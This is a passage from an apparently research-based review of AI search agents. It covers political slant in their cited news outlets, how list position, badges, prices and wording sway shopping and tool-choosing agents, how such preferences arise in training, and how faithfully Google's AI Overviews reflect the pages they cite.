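Yang's figures suggest a strong lean to the left if a neutral agent would cite left-leaning and right-leaning outlets equally often. Minici and colleagues instead measure slant relative to Google News. The two results are compatible, because an agent can cite far more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets and still lean less to the left than Google News.

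Google News may itself lean left, so GPT-4o Mini and Claude could be to the right of it and still lean left. Yang cites earlier audits in which Google's search results and top stories leaned left, and the Media Research Center (2026), a conservative watchdog, says the same of Google News.

Slant can also be judged against the political leaning of the population. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) compares the Icelandic outlets that a web-search assistant cited with a national survey of their audiences. Of 153 citations to outlets in the survey, 57% went to those with right-leaning audiences, and the cited outlets' audiences were on average to the right of the population. Only nine outlets were involved, so a few popular sites could explain the result, but it does show that the slant is not always to the left.

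A model can only choose from the pages it retrieved, so those pages are the best baseline for judging the model's own slant. Dai and colleagues' experiment has this baseline, and the split between left and right was at most about 55 to 45. In Yang's data from live searches, left-leaning outlets outnumbered right-leaning ones by roughly 20 to 1 for Perplexity and by more than 40 to 1 for OpenAI. Much of that imbalance therefore probably arises before the model picks its citations, although the models, questions and ratings also differed between the two studies.

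### Reliability and disputed ratings

An agent that ignores politics can still cite left-leaning outlets more often if it prefers accurate ones. Suppose a search returns 40 articles from left-leaning outlets and 40 from right-leaning outlets, and that 30 of the first group and 15 of the second come from outlets with a good record of accuracy (invented figures). An agent that picks at random from those 45 articles will cite left-leaning outlets twice as often, on average, as right-leaning ones.

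The models seem to favour reliable outlets, as the last column of Yang's results suggests, and Khan and colleagues asked for an article that met journalistic standards. Neither Khan's team nor Dai's compared left- and right-leaning outlets with the same reliability rating. The swaps therefore show that an outlet's name affects the models' choices, but not whether the models respond to its politics or its reputation. Swapping names between equally reliable outlets on opposite political sides would help separate the two.

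The preference can be unfair even if reputation fully explains it, since agents can pass over a well-reported article from a right-leaning outlet because of who published it.

Any such test also depends on ratings that people dispute. In Minici and colleagues' audit, the outlets Claude chose were slightly less factual than those in Google News according to Media Bias/Fact Check, but more reliable according to the list of sources that Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain.

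Ratings of political leaning vary too. Yang's method rates the *New York Times* and CNN as centrist, while AllSides rates both as left of centre. Yang's method also labels the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC as left-leaning because of who shared their links in the United States, which is weak evidence of their politics. Media Bias/Fact Check has categories for questionable and conspiracy sites that are separate from its left and right ones, as *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes. Researchers who use it must therefore decide whether an unreliable right-wing site counts as right-wing. All these ratings apply to whole outlets, so they may not fit a particular article, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

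Models recognise famous outlets easily, but they may not recognise partisan sites that imitate local newspapers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested seven chatbots in September 2026 and found that 48.2% of 168 answers about elections cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). NewsGuard sells reliability labels, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. In an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, ChatGPT cited fake local news sites that promoted Democrats (Smith, *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats*, 2026). Nobody has established who runs these sites.

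### Licensing deals and blocked crawlers

Business decisions also affect which outlets an agent can cite. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that most major established news sites block the software AI companies use to collect web pages, because the companies do not pay for access (FDD, 2026). Many of these sites also have paywalls. State-run media are usually free to read, so agents often send users there.

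Blocking may explain part of the slant that Minici and colleagues measured. The *New York Times* and the *Guardian* were consistently more prominent in Google News than in the three models' results. Both papers are usually considered left of centre, so showing them less would move a model's results to the right of Google News's even if the model had no political preference.

Licensing deals may have a similar effect. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with a publicly documented OpenAI partnership. GPT-4o Mini ranked these outlets higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its results. *The Atlantic*, which signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024, was the eighth most cited news outlet for OpenAI's models in Yang's data, but was not among the top 20 for Google or Perplexity. These comparisons can't prove that the deals caused the differences, since OpenAI may have chosen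 partners whose work its models already favoured. A deal also does not guarantee prominence. The *Guardian* was not prominent in the audit, although it had announced a deal three months earlier, in February 2025.

### From cited outlets to political bias

The political leaning of the outlets an agent cites also doesn't reliably indicate the leaning of its answers. In a *Washington Post* test, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. In Yang's data from 2025, OpenAI's models cited the smallest share of left-leaning outlets and Google's the largest. If citations revealed the slant of answers, one would expect the opposite order, though the comparison is between different generations of models. FDD found that answers are often more balanced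 than the pages they cite, so a reader who follows the links to check a claim may find more partisan material.

In a broader test, the company Forum AI judged that 90% of the answers four chatbots gave about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The figure combines three kinds of failure, so it does not show how many answers were slanted.

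Critics on the right say chatbots rely disproportionately on left-wing media, as Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center told Fox News. Google replied that it designed Gemini to give neutral answers. Both swap experiments support part of Schneider's claim, since the models favoured left-leaning outlets over right-leaning ones that covered the same events.

Neither swap experiment could show whether agents tend to miss stories that appear mainly in right-leaning outlets, because AllSides supplies only events that both sides covered. Fox News reported a possible example. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for the latest major developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. Their answers included little or nothing about the contents of offensive old Reddit posts that Fox had just reported, though Grok credited the report. This is weak evidence of a general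 pattern, because Fox asked a single question about its own story.

Someone on the left could reply that agents shouldn't aim for equal numbers of citations, because they might have to cite less accurate outlets to reach them. They could also point out that two of the three models in Minici and colleagues' audit were to the right of Google News. Claude's frequent use of official pages, including whitehouse.gov, may also be a concern, because these pages give the government's own account of its policies. They are primary sources, but Minici and colleagues warn that government communication can contain propaganda. A count of left- and right-leaning newspapers would also miss such slant.

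## What else sways an agent's choice, and where do its preferences come from?

A source's name can sway an agent's choice between equally good items. Agents also respond to an item's place in the list, its badges, small differences in price and rating, and the wording of its description. Several teams have varied these cues one at a time, mostly in shopping tasks.

### Place in the list

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They copied real Amazon listings in eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, and made 500 versions of the page for each category. In every version they shuffled the products' positions, assigned badges at random and slightly changed the prices, ratings and review counts. The agent looked at a screenshot and bought one product for a shopper who had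 stated no requirements. Because the positions were random, differences in product quality can't explain the average effect of position on the agent's choices.

For each agent, the researchers estimated a score U for every product, which adds up the effects of its place, badges, price, rating, reviews and general appeal. The chance that the agent buys product j is then:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8))

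If position did not matter, the agent would buy each of eight identical products 12.5% of the time. The estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the second one in the top row 27% of the time. GPT-4.1 favoured the top left corner, which it would choose 37% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned less strongly, towards the right of the top row. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, so the way the models read images is not the only cause. The favoured position can also change when a model is updated. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, and the official release favoured the top one.

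Agents sometimes favour a later option over the first. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between two product pages in separate browser tabs. When the products had the same price and rating, most models favoured the page they opened second. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 47 percentage points. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the first product. GPT-5 and o3 showed no significant effect of order in this test.

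Place seems to matter most when the agent has little else to go on. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied how models choose between tools, which are outside services such as weather forecasts that an agent can call. They collected ten groups of five interchangeable tools, wrote 100 requests for each group and showed every list in five rotations. For K tools, they measured bias as the distance between each tool's share of the selections, P_i, and an equal share:

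bias = ½ × (|P_1 − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K|)

The result is the fraction of selections that would have to move to make the shares equal. Across seven models, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The same figure for positions in the list ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. DeepSeek V3.2 had the weakest preference between tools and the strongest between positions. Within groups of tools, too, models tended to rely on position when they had no favourite tool.

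### Badges and endorsements

In the mock shop, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to a product's score with Claude Sonnet 4, which multiplies its odds of selection by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of selection would rise to 24%, compared with 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label would lower the same 10% chance to 8% or 9%, though real shops often give sponsored items a better position too. A notice that only a few were left reduced purchases by Gemini and had no clear effect on the other two models.

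Cherep and colleagues tested ten sentences by adding one at a time under a product's title. The most effective named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. When two products had the same price and rating, the sentences moved GPT-5's choices by an average of 53 points in the intended direction. When price and rating differed by ordinary amounts, the average shift was 13 points for GPT-5, 37 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 10 for the 30 people who made the same choices.

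Win rates have a ceiling, however. If an agent picks two different badges nearly 100% of the time, the rates cannot show which badge is stronger. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore measured each cue in money. They showed models two pairs of headphones with the same price, rating and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised the price of that one in steps, up to 26% above the other, while balancing the order. If S(g) is the share of choices that go to the product with the sentence when it costs g percent more, then:

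price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 50%

The table gives this premium for three of the models.

| Sentence added to the product | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice" | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Best-seller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number 1 best-seller, chosen by over 100,000 | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
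| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (other product: 1 in 10 returns it) | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with few left in stock 95% of the time, but it stopped favouring that product once it cost 1.6% more. When the cue was instead that 9 in 10 buyers keep the product, GPT-4o chose it only 72% of the time, but still favoured it at prices up to 22% higher. Counting only how often each product was chosen would have wrongly suggested that low stock was the stronger cue.

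The premium for a cue depends on the model's sensitivity to price as well as the cue's strength, so a low premium does not always mean a weak cue. At equal prices, every model that engaged with the task favoured the experts' choice, but Claude Sonnet's premium was low because the model is very sensitive to price. Amazon's small Nova Micro bought the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more, so its very high premiums for some cues mostly reflect insensitivity to price.

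An expert recommendation is evidence of quality, so an agent that pays extra for it may be serving the buyer well. GPT-4o also took the experts' field into account. It would pay 21.6% more for a coffee machine recommended by suitable experts, but only 1.9% more for one recommended by audio experts. Paying more because of the sentences about returns is harder to defend, since both products have the same return rate. The difference in wording did not affect Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that the mistake is avoidable. Buecheler and colleagues published in October 2026, but most of the models they tested are much older, and they used only six pairs of products per category for each cue. The ranking of the cues is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

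### Prices and ratings

Ratings had an even larger effect in Cherep and colleagues' experiment. In 15 of the 17 models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 21 to 81 points, compared with a non-significant 5 points for people. When the ratings were equal, price became the main influence, and Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product reached 93 points. Large gaps in price or rating did not have much more effect than small ones, so the agents seem to follow a simple rule, checking the rating first and the price second.

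Choosing the higher-rated product is a sensible rule for an agent that knows nothing about the user, even though it makes agents look far more biased than people in this comparison. The human participants may have relied on their own tastes, which an agent would not know. The rule becomes a problem when ratings are a poor measure of quality. Cherep and colleagues cite earlier research that found only a weak link between customer ratings and objective tests.

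Agents can also overlook an advantage that should decide their choice. Allouah and colleagues gave them products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o chose a different product 72% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 29% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the higher-rated one. When one product was slightly cheaper instead, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 9% of trials. Larger gaps led to fewer mistakes. Each mistake does little harm, but a seller who cuts prices by 1% can't rely on an agent to choose the cheaper product.

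### Descriptions and machine-written text

Blankenstein and colleagues examined seven properties of tools and found that the best predictor of selection was how closely a tool's description matched the user's request in meaning, but all seven together explained less than 40% of the variation. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools shifted about a third of Gemini's selections, though the effect differed greatly between groups of tools.

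Smaller changes, such as rewriting a product description, have less effect. Buecheler and colleagues had a model write twelve truthful versions of one product description, with the same facts and selling points. GPT-4o would accept a premium of 2.3% to 8.0%, depending on the version. Allouah and colleagues asked a model to improve a product's description without inventing features, and the product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference. The largest gain was 24 points, for a phone cover.

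Agents may also favour a description because a model wrote it. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had five language models choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same products, scientific papers and films. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the later, published results. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

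People do not always prefer human writing. For paper abstracts, the human judges in the 2024 version of the study chose GPT-4's text 167 times and the human text 88 times. The five models chose machine-written abstracts about 61% of the time on average, so they did not clearly differ from people here. The gap between models and people was clearest for product descriptions.

A model might favour its own writing in particular. To test this, Żatuchin compared how often models chose their own text with how often they chose other models' text, adjusting for how attractive each model's writing is and how readily each model chooses machine text. The advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points. A seller would therefore gain little by matching the writing model to the buying agent. Models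 may share a taste for machine text because it is familiar. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher marks to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. All the models in the reanalysis are old by late 2026 standards.

### How preferences could arise in training

The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so researchers cannot look up where a preference came from. They can instead search public collections of text or train small models themselves.

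The simplest explanation for why a model associates a source with quality is that the two often appear together in its training text, but this does not account for how models rank news outlets. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large public text collections. Fox News appeared with it often but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often and ranked high. This is not very surprising, since people also use the phrase when they accuse an outlet of falling short. The test leaves open whether models learn from what the text says about each outlet.

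Exposure alone can make a model choose a tool more often. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on about 3.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text filled with the description of one language-detection tool. The model's use of that tool rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training, but only to 12.8% by the end. This was still below the 20% that an equal split among the five tools would give.

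Song and colleagues tested a more specific explanation. If the better of two products often happens to come from the same shop during preference training, the model could learn to rely on the shop's name instead of checking the product. In real searches, the sources that agents favour tend to satisfy more of the user's requirements, so real training data may contain a similar pattern.

The researchers invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto-Varnis and Temnuki-Dalnuki, which no model could know. They then substituted these names for the real shop names in 5,000 pairs of real products, in which one product met exactly one more of the shopper's requirements than the other. They trained three small models to choose the better product through direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of good and bad answers. The good answer always named the better product, whichever shop sold it.

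The versions of the training differed only in the share of pairs in which the target shop had the better product. After training, the researchers gave the models new pairs of products that met the requirements equally well.

| Target shop had the better product in | How often the model later chose it from an equal pair |
|---|---|
| 50% of training pairs | 49% to 51% |
| 80% of training pairs | 70% to 75% |
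| 20% of training pairs | 25% to 29% |

The models learned to favour a shop because its name helped them predict the right answer, not because anyone rewarded them for favouring it. This is good evidence that ordinary preference training can create a source preference, but it doesn't show that the preferences of commercial models arose this way. An 80% pairing is also a strong pattern, and real data may contain weaker ones.

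Researchers disagree about which stage of training matters most. Khan and colleagues found that two models with the same base had different preferences, which suggests that the later stages matter most. They contrast this with work by Itzhak and colleagues, who traced most human-like reasoning biases to pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Both stages may contribute, since Blankenstein and colleagues changed a preference with extra text and Song and colleagues did so with preference training.

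Preferences could also grow after a system is in use. Han and colleagues mathematically analysed recommenders that predict a user's next choice using the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They found that small differences in how often items appear in the data can become much larger differences in exposure. If users follow the recommendations and the platform retrains on the resulting clicks, the range of items narrows, and rarely chosen ones disappear first. The researchers identified a risk but did not measure how fast this happens on any real platform.

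### Guessing what a listing leaves out

A source preference may also depend on what the agent can see. Song and colleagues noticed that agents guessed the price from the shop when listings did not give one. In one such case, an agent chose a children's T-shirt set from Walmart over shirts on eBay because of "typical Walmart pricing".

To test how much such guesses matter, the researchers paired products that met the same requirements, one from a shop the agent preferred and one from a shop it avoided. They then added the same suitable price to both listings. In separate tests, they left the price out and instead added a sentence to the system prompt, saying either that the web address had no relation to the price or that the avoided shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often the agent chose the preferred shop at the start and after each change.

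| Model | Share at the start | Same price added | Address unrelated to price | Avoided shop usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Supplying the price reduced the preference in all five models, which supports the idea that they had been guessing it. But in three of them the drop was about 7 points or less, and Qwen still chose the preferred shop 94% of the time. Guesses about price therefore explain only a small part of the preference in those three models. The agents may also have been guessing other details, such as material or colour, or they may have followed the name whatever the details were.

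### What reduces the bias, and what it costs

Balanced training had the clearest effect. Before training, Song and colleagues' three small models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of pairs of equal products. After training in which each shop had the better product half the time, they chose Amazon in 50% to 52%. An operator that rents a model from another company may not have the access needed to train it this way. Someone must also decide which sources to balance, and a mistake can create a new bias. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, the models later chose it 18% to 25% of the time. Balancing could also remove preferences that users would want, such as a preference for peer-reviewed journals.

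Supplying missing facts has fewer drawbacks because it also helps the agent judge the item, but the facts can be hard to get. A shop can require its sellers to state a price or a material. An agent that searches the open web has to open more pages to find such facts, which takes time and money, and sometimes the information doesn't exist.

Hiding source names is easier. In Song and colleagues' tests, it narrowed the gap between preferred and avoided sources by about 12 points but did not close it. An operator could hide the names during selection and show them to the user afterwards, but the agent still could not consider a source's reputation, even when it would help.

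Randomising the order prevents any seller from always benefiting from the best place. It does not improve individual choices, because each user still gets whatever the agent favours in the order it sees. It also discards the search engine's ranking, which may have put the best items first.

A more thorough method is to run the agent on the same items in several orders and keep those it selects consistently. With the full rotation that Song and colleagues used, selecting from nine results costs about nine times as much. The runs may also produce different selections. Żatuchin analysed the parts of Laurito and colleagues' data that recorded the order and found that, in the typical run, swapping the two texts reversed the model's choice for about 40% of items.

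Blankenstein and colleagues used a small model to remove the tools that could not do the job, then had a program pick one of the rest at random. This made the selections much more even. The filter almost never let through an unsuitable tool, but it removed 11% of the suitable ones, and 23% when only two tools were suitable. Random choice works well for interchangeable tools but would be a poor way to choose a hotel, because two hotels that both meet the traveller's conditions can still differ in price, comfort and location.

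General instructions hardly help. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, telling an agent to ignore position did not substantially reduce the effect of position. Song and colleagues stated that the address had no relation to the price, which changed almost nothing, and Khan and colleagues had no more success when they told models not to be biased towards any news outlet. Stating that the avoided shop was usually cheap did work, but this replaces one assumption about the shop with another that may be false, and the operator has to know which shop the agent avoids.

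Instructions work better when they name something the agent should look for. Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to focus on price. When told to focus on delivery, it chose the fastest seller 69% of the time, up from 54%, but gave less weight to price. In the mock shop, an instruction to put price first and ignore position also reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, though position still had some effect.

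Users can similarly influence an agent by stating what they want. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations, endorsements had almost no effect. When told that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents chose the endorsed product nearly every time and paid little attention to price or rating. They treated a mild statement of preference almost as an absolute rule. A traveller who mentions a tight budget could therefore end up with the cheapest room in Lisbon, even if a much better one costs only €5 more.

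## How faithfully do AI summaries report the pages they draw on?

Claim fidelity is how well the pages an agent cites support the statements in its summary. It differs from truth, because a summary can faithfully repeat a page's mistake or state a true fact that none of its cited pages mention. Readers still depend on claim fidelity because the links are the only evidence the summary gives them.

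### When an AI Overview appears

Xu and colleagues measured how faithfully the claims in Google's AI Overviews reflect the pages they cite. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, their software collected the searches trending in the United States in 19 categories. It entered each one into Google from a server in Virginia, using a fresh browser with no search history, and saved any overview and the pages it cited. It ran 55,393 searches. About half were about sport, so the sample represents searches about big events better than everyday questions.

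Only 13.7% of the searches produced an overview, but the rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Searches that began with "how" produced one 84% of the time, and those that began with "who" 48% of the time. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the topic. If so, the people who see the most overviews are also the least likely to notice mistakes in them.

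Overviews appeared for 7.5% of searches about politics and 9.6% of those about law and government, which fits Google's stated caution on sensitive topics. But they appeared for 26.6% of health searches, well above the average.

*The Rise of AI Search*, a study by Aral, Li and Zuo, reports a much higher overall rate, with overviews for 67% of its US searches in 2025. About two thirds of its searches were questions, which probably explains much of the difference. The share of its Covid searches that returned an overview rose from about 1% in 2024 to 66% in 2025. Only half of the Covid overviews showed any references, compared with 92% on other topics, so many readers had no cited sources to check the answer against.

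### How the researchers scored each claim

Xu and colleagues used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each overview into single factual claims that make sense on their own. For example, one sentence about the American football draft became two claims, one giving its dates and city and the other naming its two venues. They told the model to leave out opinions, advice and anything too vague to check. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average.

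The same model then compared each claim with the full text of all the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 pm (a page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
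| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree | The film *Good Grief* is from 2024 (one page gives 2023) | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it loops around without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival | 7.0% |

The fidelity score is the share of claims with one of the first two labels:

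fidelity = (clear + vague) / all claims = 87,204 / 98,020 = 89.0%

The other 11.0% of claims were unsupported. In 4.1% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the overview or the cited pages contradicted each other. In 7.0%, no page addressed the claim.

Two people checked the model's work. In a sample of 100 overviews, fewer than 2% of the claims the model extracted were faulty, but it missed about one fact in six. In a separate sample of 100 labels, the model agreed with the people on 98, and both mistakes made an overview look more faithful than it was.

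About 42% of the overviews were fully supported, while 2.7% had support for fewer than half of their claims. If unsupported claims were spread randomly, only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would have been fully supported. The unsupported claims therefore seem to be concentrated in some overviews, and a reader can't tell which ones without opening the source pages.

### How much of the 11% is real error?

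Some of these claims probably did have support. The software could not read pages on social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so the true figure is probably between 5.3% and 11%.

Only 48% of claims in the climate category were supported by the cited pages, mostly because people were searching for the weather. Google takes its forecasts from a live data feed, and the numbers had changed by the time the study's software downloaded the cited weather page. Xu and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their measurement. Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%, followed by politics at 93.7%.

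An unsupported claim can also be true. AXS may well have been selling Coachella tickets, even though none of the cited pages mentioned it.

However, the method was lenient in other ways. A claim passed if any cited page supported it, even if the overview had linked it to a different one. The scoring excluded advice and opinions and did not penalise important omissions, so an overview could score 100% and still mislead readers.

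The overviews also change over time. When the same search produced overviews on two different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the set of cited pages was identical in 0.24%.

### Why good sources did not guarantee faithful claims

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources and the fidelity of its claims were largely independent. This is plausible because finding a page and writing about it are separate steps. The most common failure was adding a fact that none of the cited pages contained, and such a fact is unsupported however reliable those pages are. It may have come from the model's training data or from another of Google's databases.

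A model can also misreport a good page. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a Google answer stating that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection, when the study it referred to had found that higher risk in women who had opted out of an abortion. Using a more prestigious study would not have prevented this mistake. A model that accurately copies a poor page can still get a perfect fidelity score.

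The finished text therefore needs checking even when the sources are better. Aral and colleagues suggest linking every important claim to the exact passage that supports it. A reader could then find a misreading with one click, although the links would not stop the model from making it.

### Which pages the overviews cite

On average, 29.8% of the websites that a Google AI Overview cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, and only 25% were among the top five, although Google describes AI Overviews as showing information backed up by top web results. The cited websites from outside the first page had slightly higher credibility ratings than the others, and far fewer of them were social media sites.

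The researchers found display advertising on 50.6% of the cited pages, but the true share is higher because they counted social media pages as having no adverts. In a field experiment that PPC Land describes, overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%. Google's search adverts appeared on 2.2% of the results pages that had an overview, sometimes above it but never inside it. That figure would probably be higher for shopping searches, which were rare in the sample.

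### The dispute over source credibility

Two studies compared Google's AI Overviews with the first page of its ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found that the overviews cite more credible websites, while Aral and colleagues found that they cite less credible ones.

Xu and colleagues used PC1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of ratings by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The average was 0.732 for pages cited in overviews and 0.611 for ordinary results. Aral and colleagues used the three credibility levels of Media Bias/Fact Check. They merged the medium and low levels and measured the share of websites in each of the two resulting groups.

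The overview can cite websites with a higher average credibility score than those on the first page, even if a smaller share of them have high credibility. Suppose the first page has six websites that score 0.9 and four that score 0.2, while the overview cites five that score 0.9 and five that score 0.6 (invented figures). If "high credibility" starts at 0.7, 60% of the websites on the first page qualify, against 50% of those in the overview. But the overview's average is higher, at 0.75 against 0.62, because none of its websites score below 0.6.

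However, the choice of rating can't be the whole explanation, because the overviews still scored higher, at 0.696 to 0.590, when Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's scores for factual accuracy. The two studies also differ in other ways. Aral and colleagues searched from 243 countries in 2024 and 2025, with queries mostly taken from older research collections. Their ratings covered only about a fifth of the websites, whereas PC1 covered 60% of the pages cited in overviews and 49% of the ordinary results.

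The overviews probably score higher mainly because they cite less social media, not because they choose better news outlets. Social media and similar sites supplied 41% of ordinary results but only 14% of the overviews' citations. When Xu and colleagues kept only the websites covered by each of two further ratings, the gap in PC1 almost disappeared, falling to 0.008 with one and 0.005 with the other. The ordinary results in these samples averaged about 0.8 instead of 0.6, so most of the low-scoring websites had evidently dropped out.

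*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that other AI search products also cited mostly highly credible sources, and that Perplexity's were the most credible.

Like ratings of political leaning, credibility ratings apply to whole websites, so they can miss a weak page. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote about 16% of the sources that four AI search engines cited on politics, health and the environment. An AI-written page may be accurate, but it can also repeat another model's mistake. Memon and West warned of this in *Search Engines Post-ChatGPT* (2024), after Google's search engine had indexed text written by a chatbot. A reader who follows the link to check a mistaken claim would find a page that appears to confirm it.

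### Tests of news answers

Memon and West cite a 2023 evaluation in which Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences written by four early AI search engines. This can't be compared directly with the 89% that Xu and colleagues report for AI Overviews, because they checked single facts, which are easier to support than whole sentences, and accepted support from any cited page.

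In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify articles from excerpts (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, because they used only excerpts for which Google listed the original among its first three results. The AI tools were wrong about 60% of the time, and Grok 94% of the time, according to *The Rise of AI Search*. The tools rarely declined to answer, and the paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones.

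The Tow Center tested whether a tool could identify a quotation, which few people ask of a chatbot. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, have since tested ordinary questions about the news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding words that imply a judgement the source did not make).

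They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants had one in 30% to 37%. Apart from sourcing, problems were most common in answers about fast-moving or disputed stories. Almost half of the answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

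The broadcasters' own journalists did the rating, and the broadcasters have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. This may have caused some of the sourcing problems by leading assistants to name the broadcaster even when they could not find a suitable page.

The assistants were improving at the time. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the later one. The models have changed a great deal since, but the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

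More recent tests in single countries are more favourable to chatbots. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers to the 22 questions it analysed were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive topics such as asylum. However, the chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules or figures as current.

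Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports on a US study in which NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A good result for a company's chatbot therefore does not show that its search summaries are equally reliable.

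### Kinds of distortion

The tests cover several kinds of mistake, some much easier to detect than others. The most obvious kind is invention. *The Rise of AI Search* reports that when someone asked Perplexity and the Arc search engine about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist, both explained it confidently and supplied references. A claim-by-claim check would catch this if the checker opened the references and found nothing about the theory.

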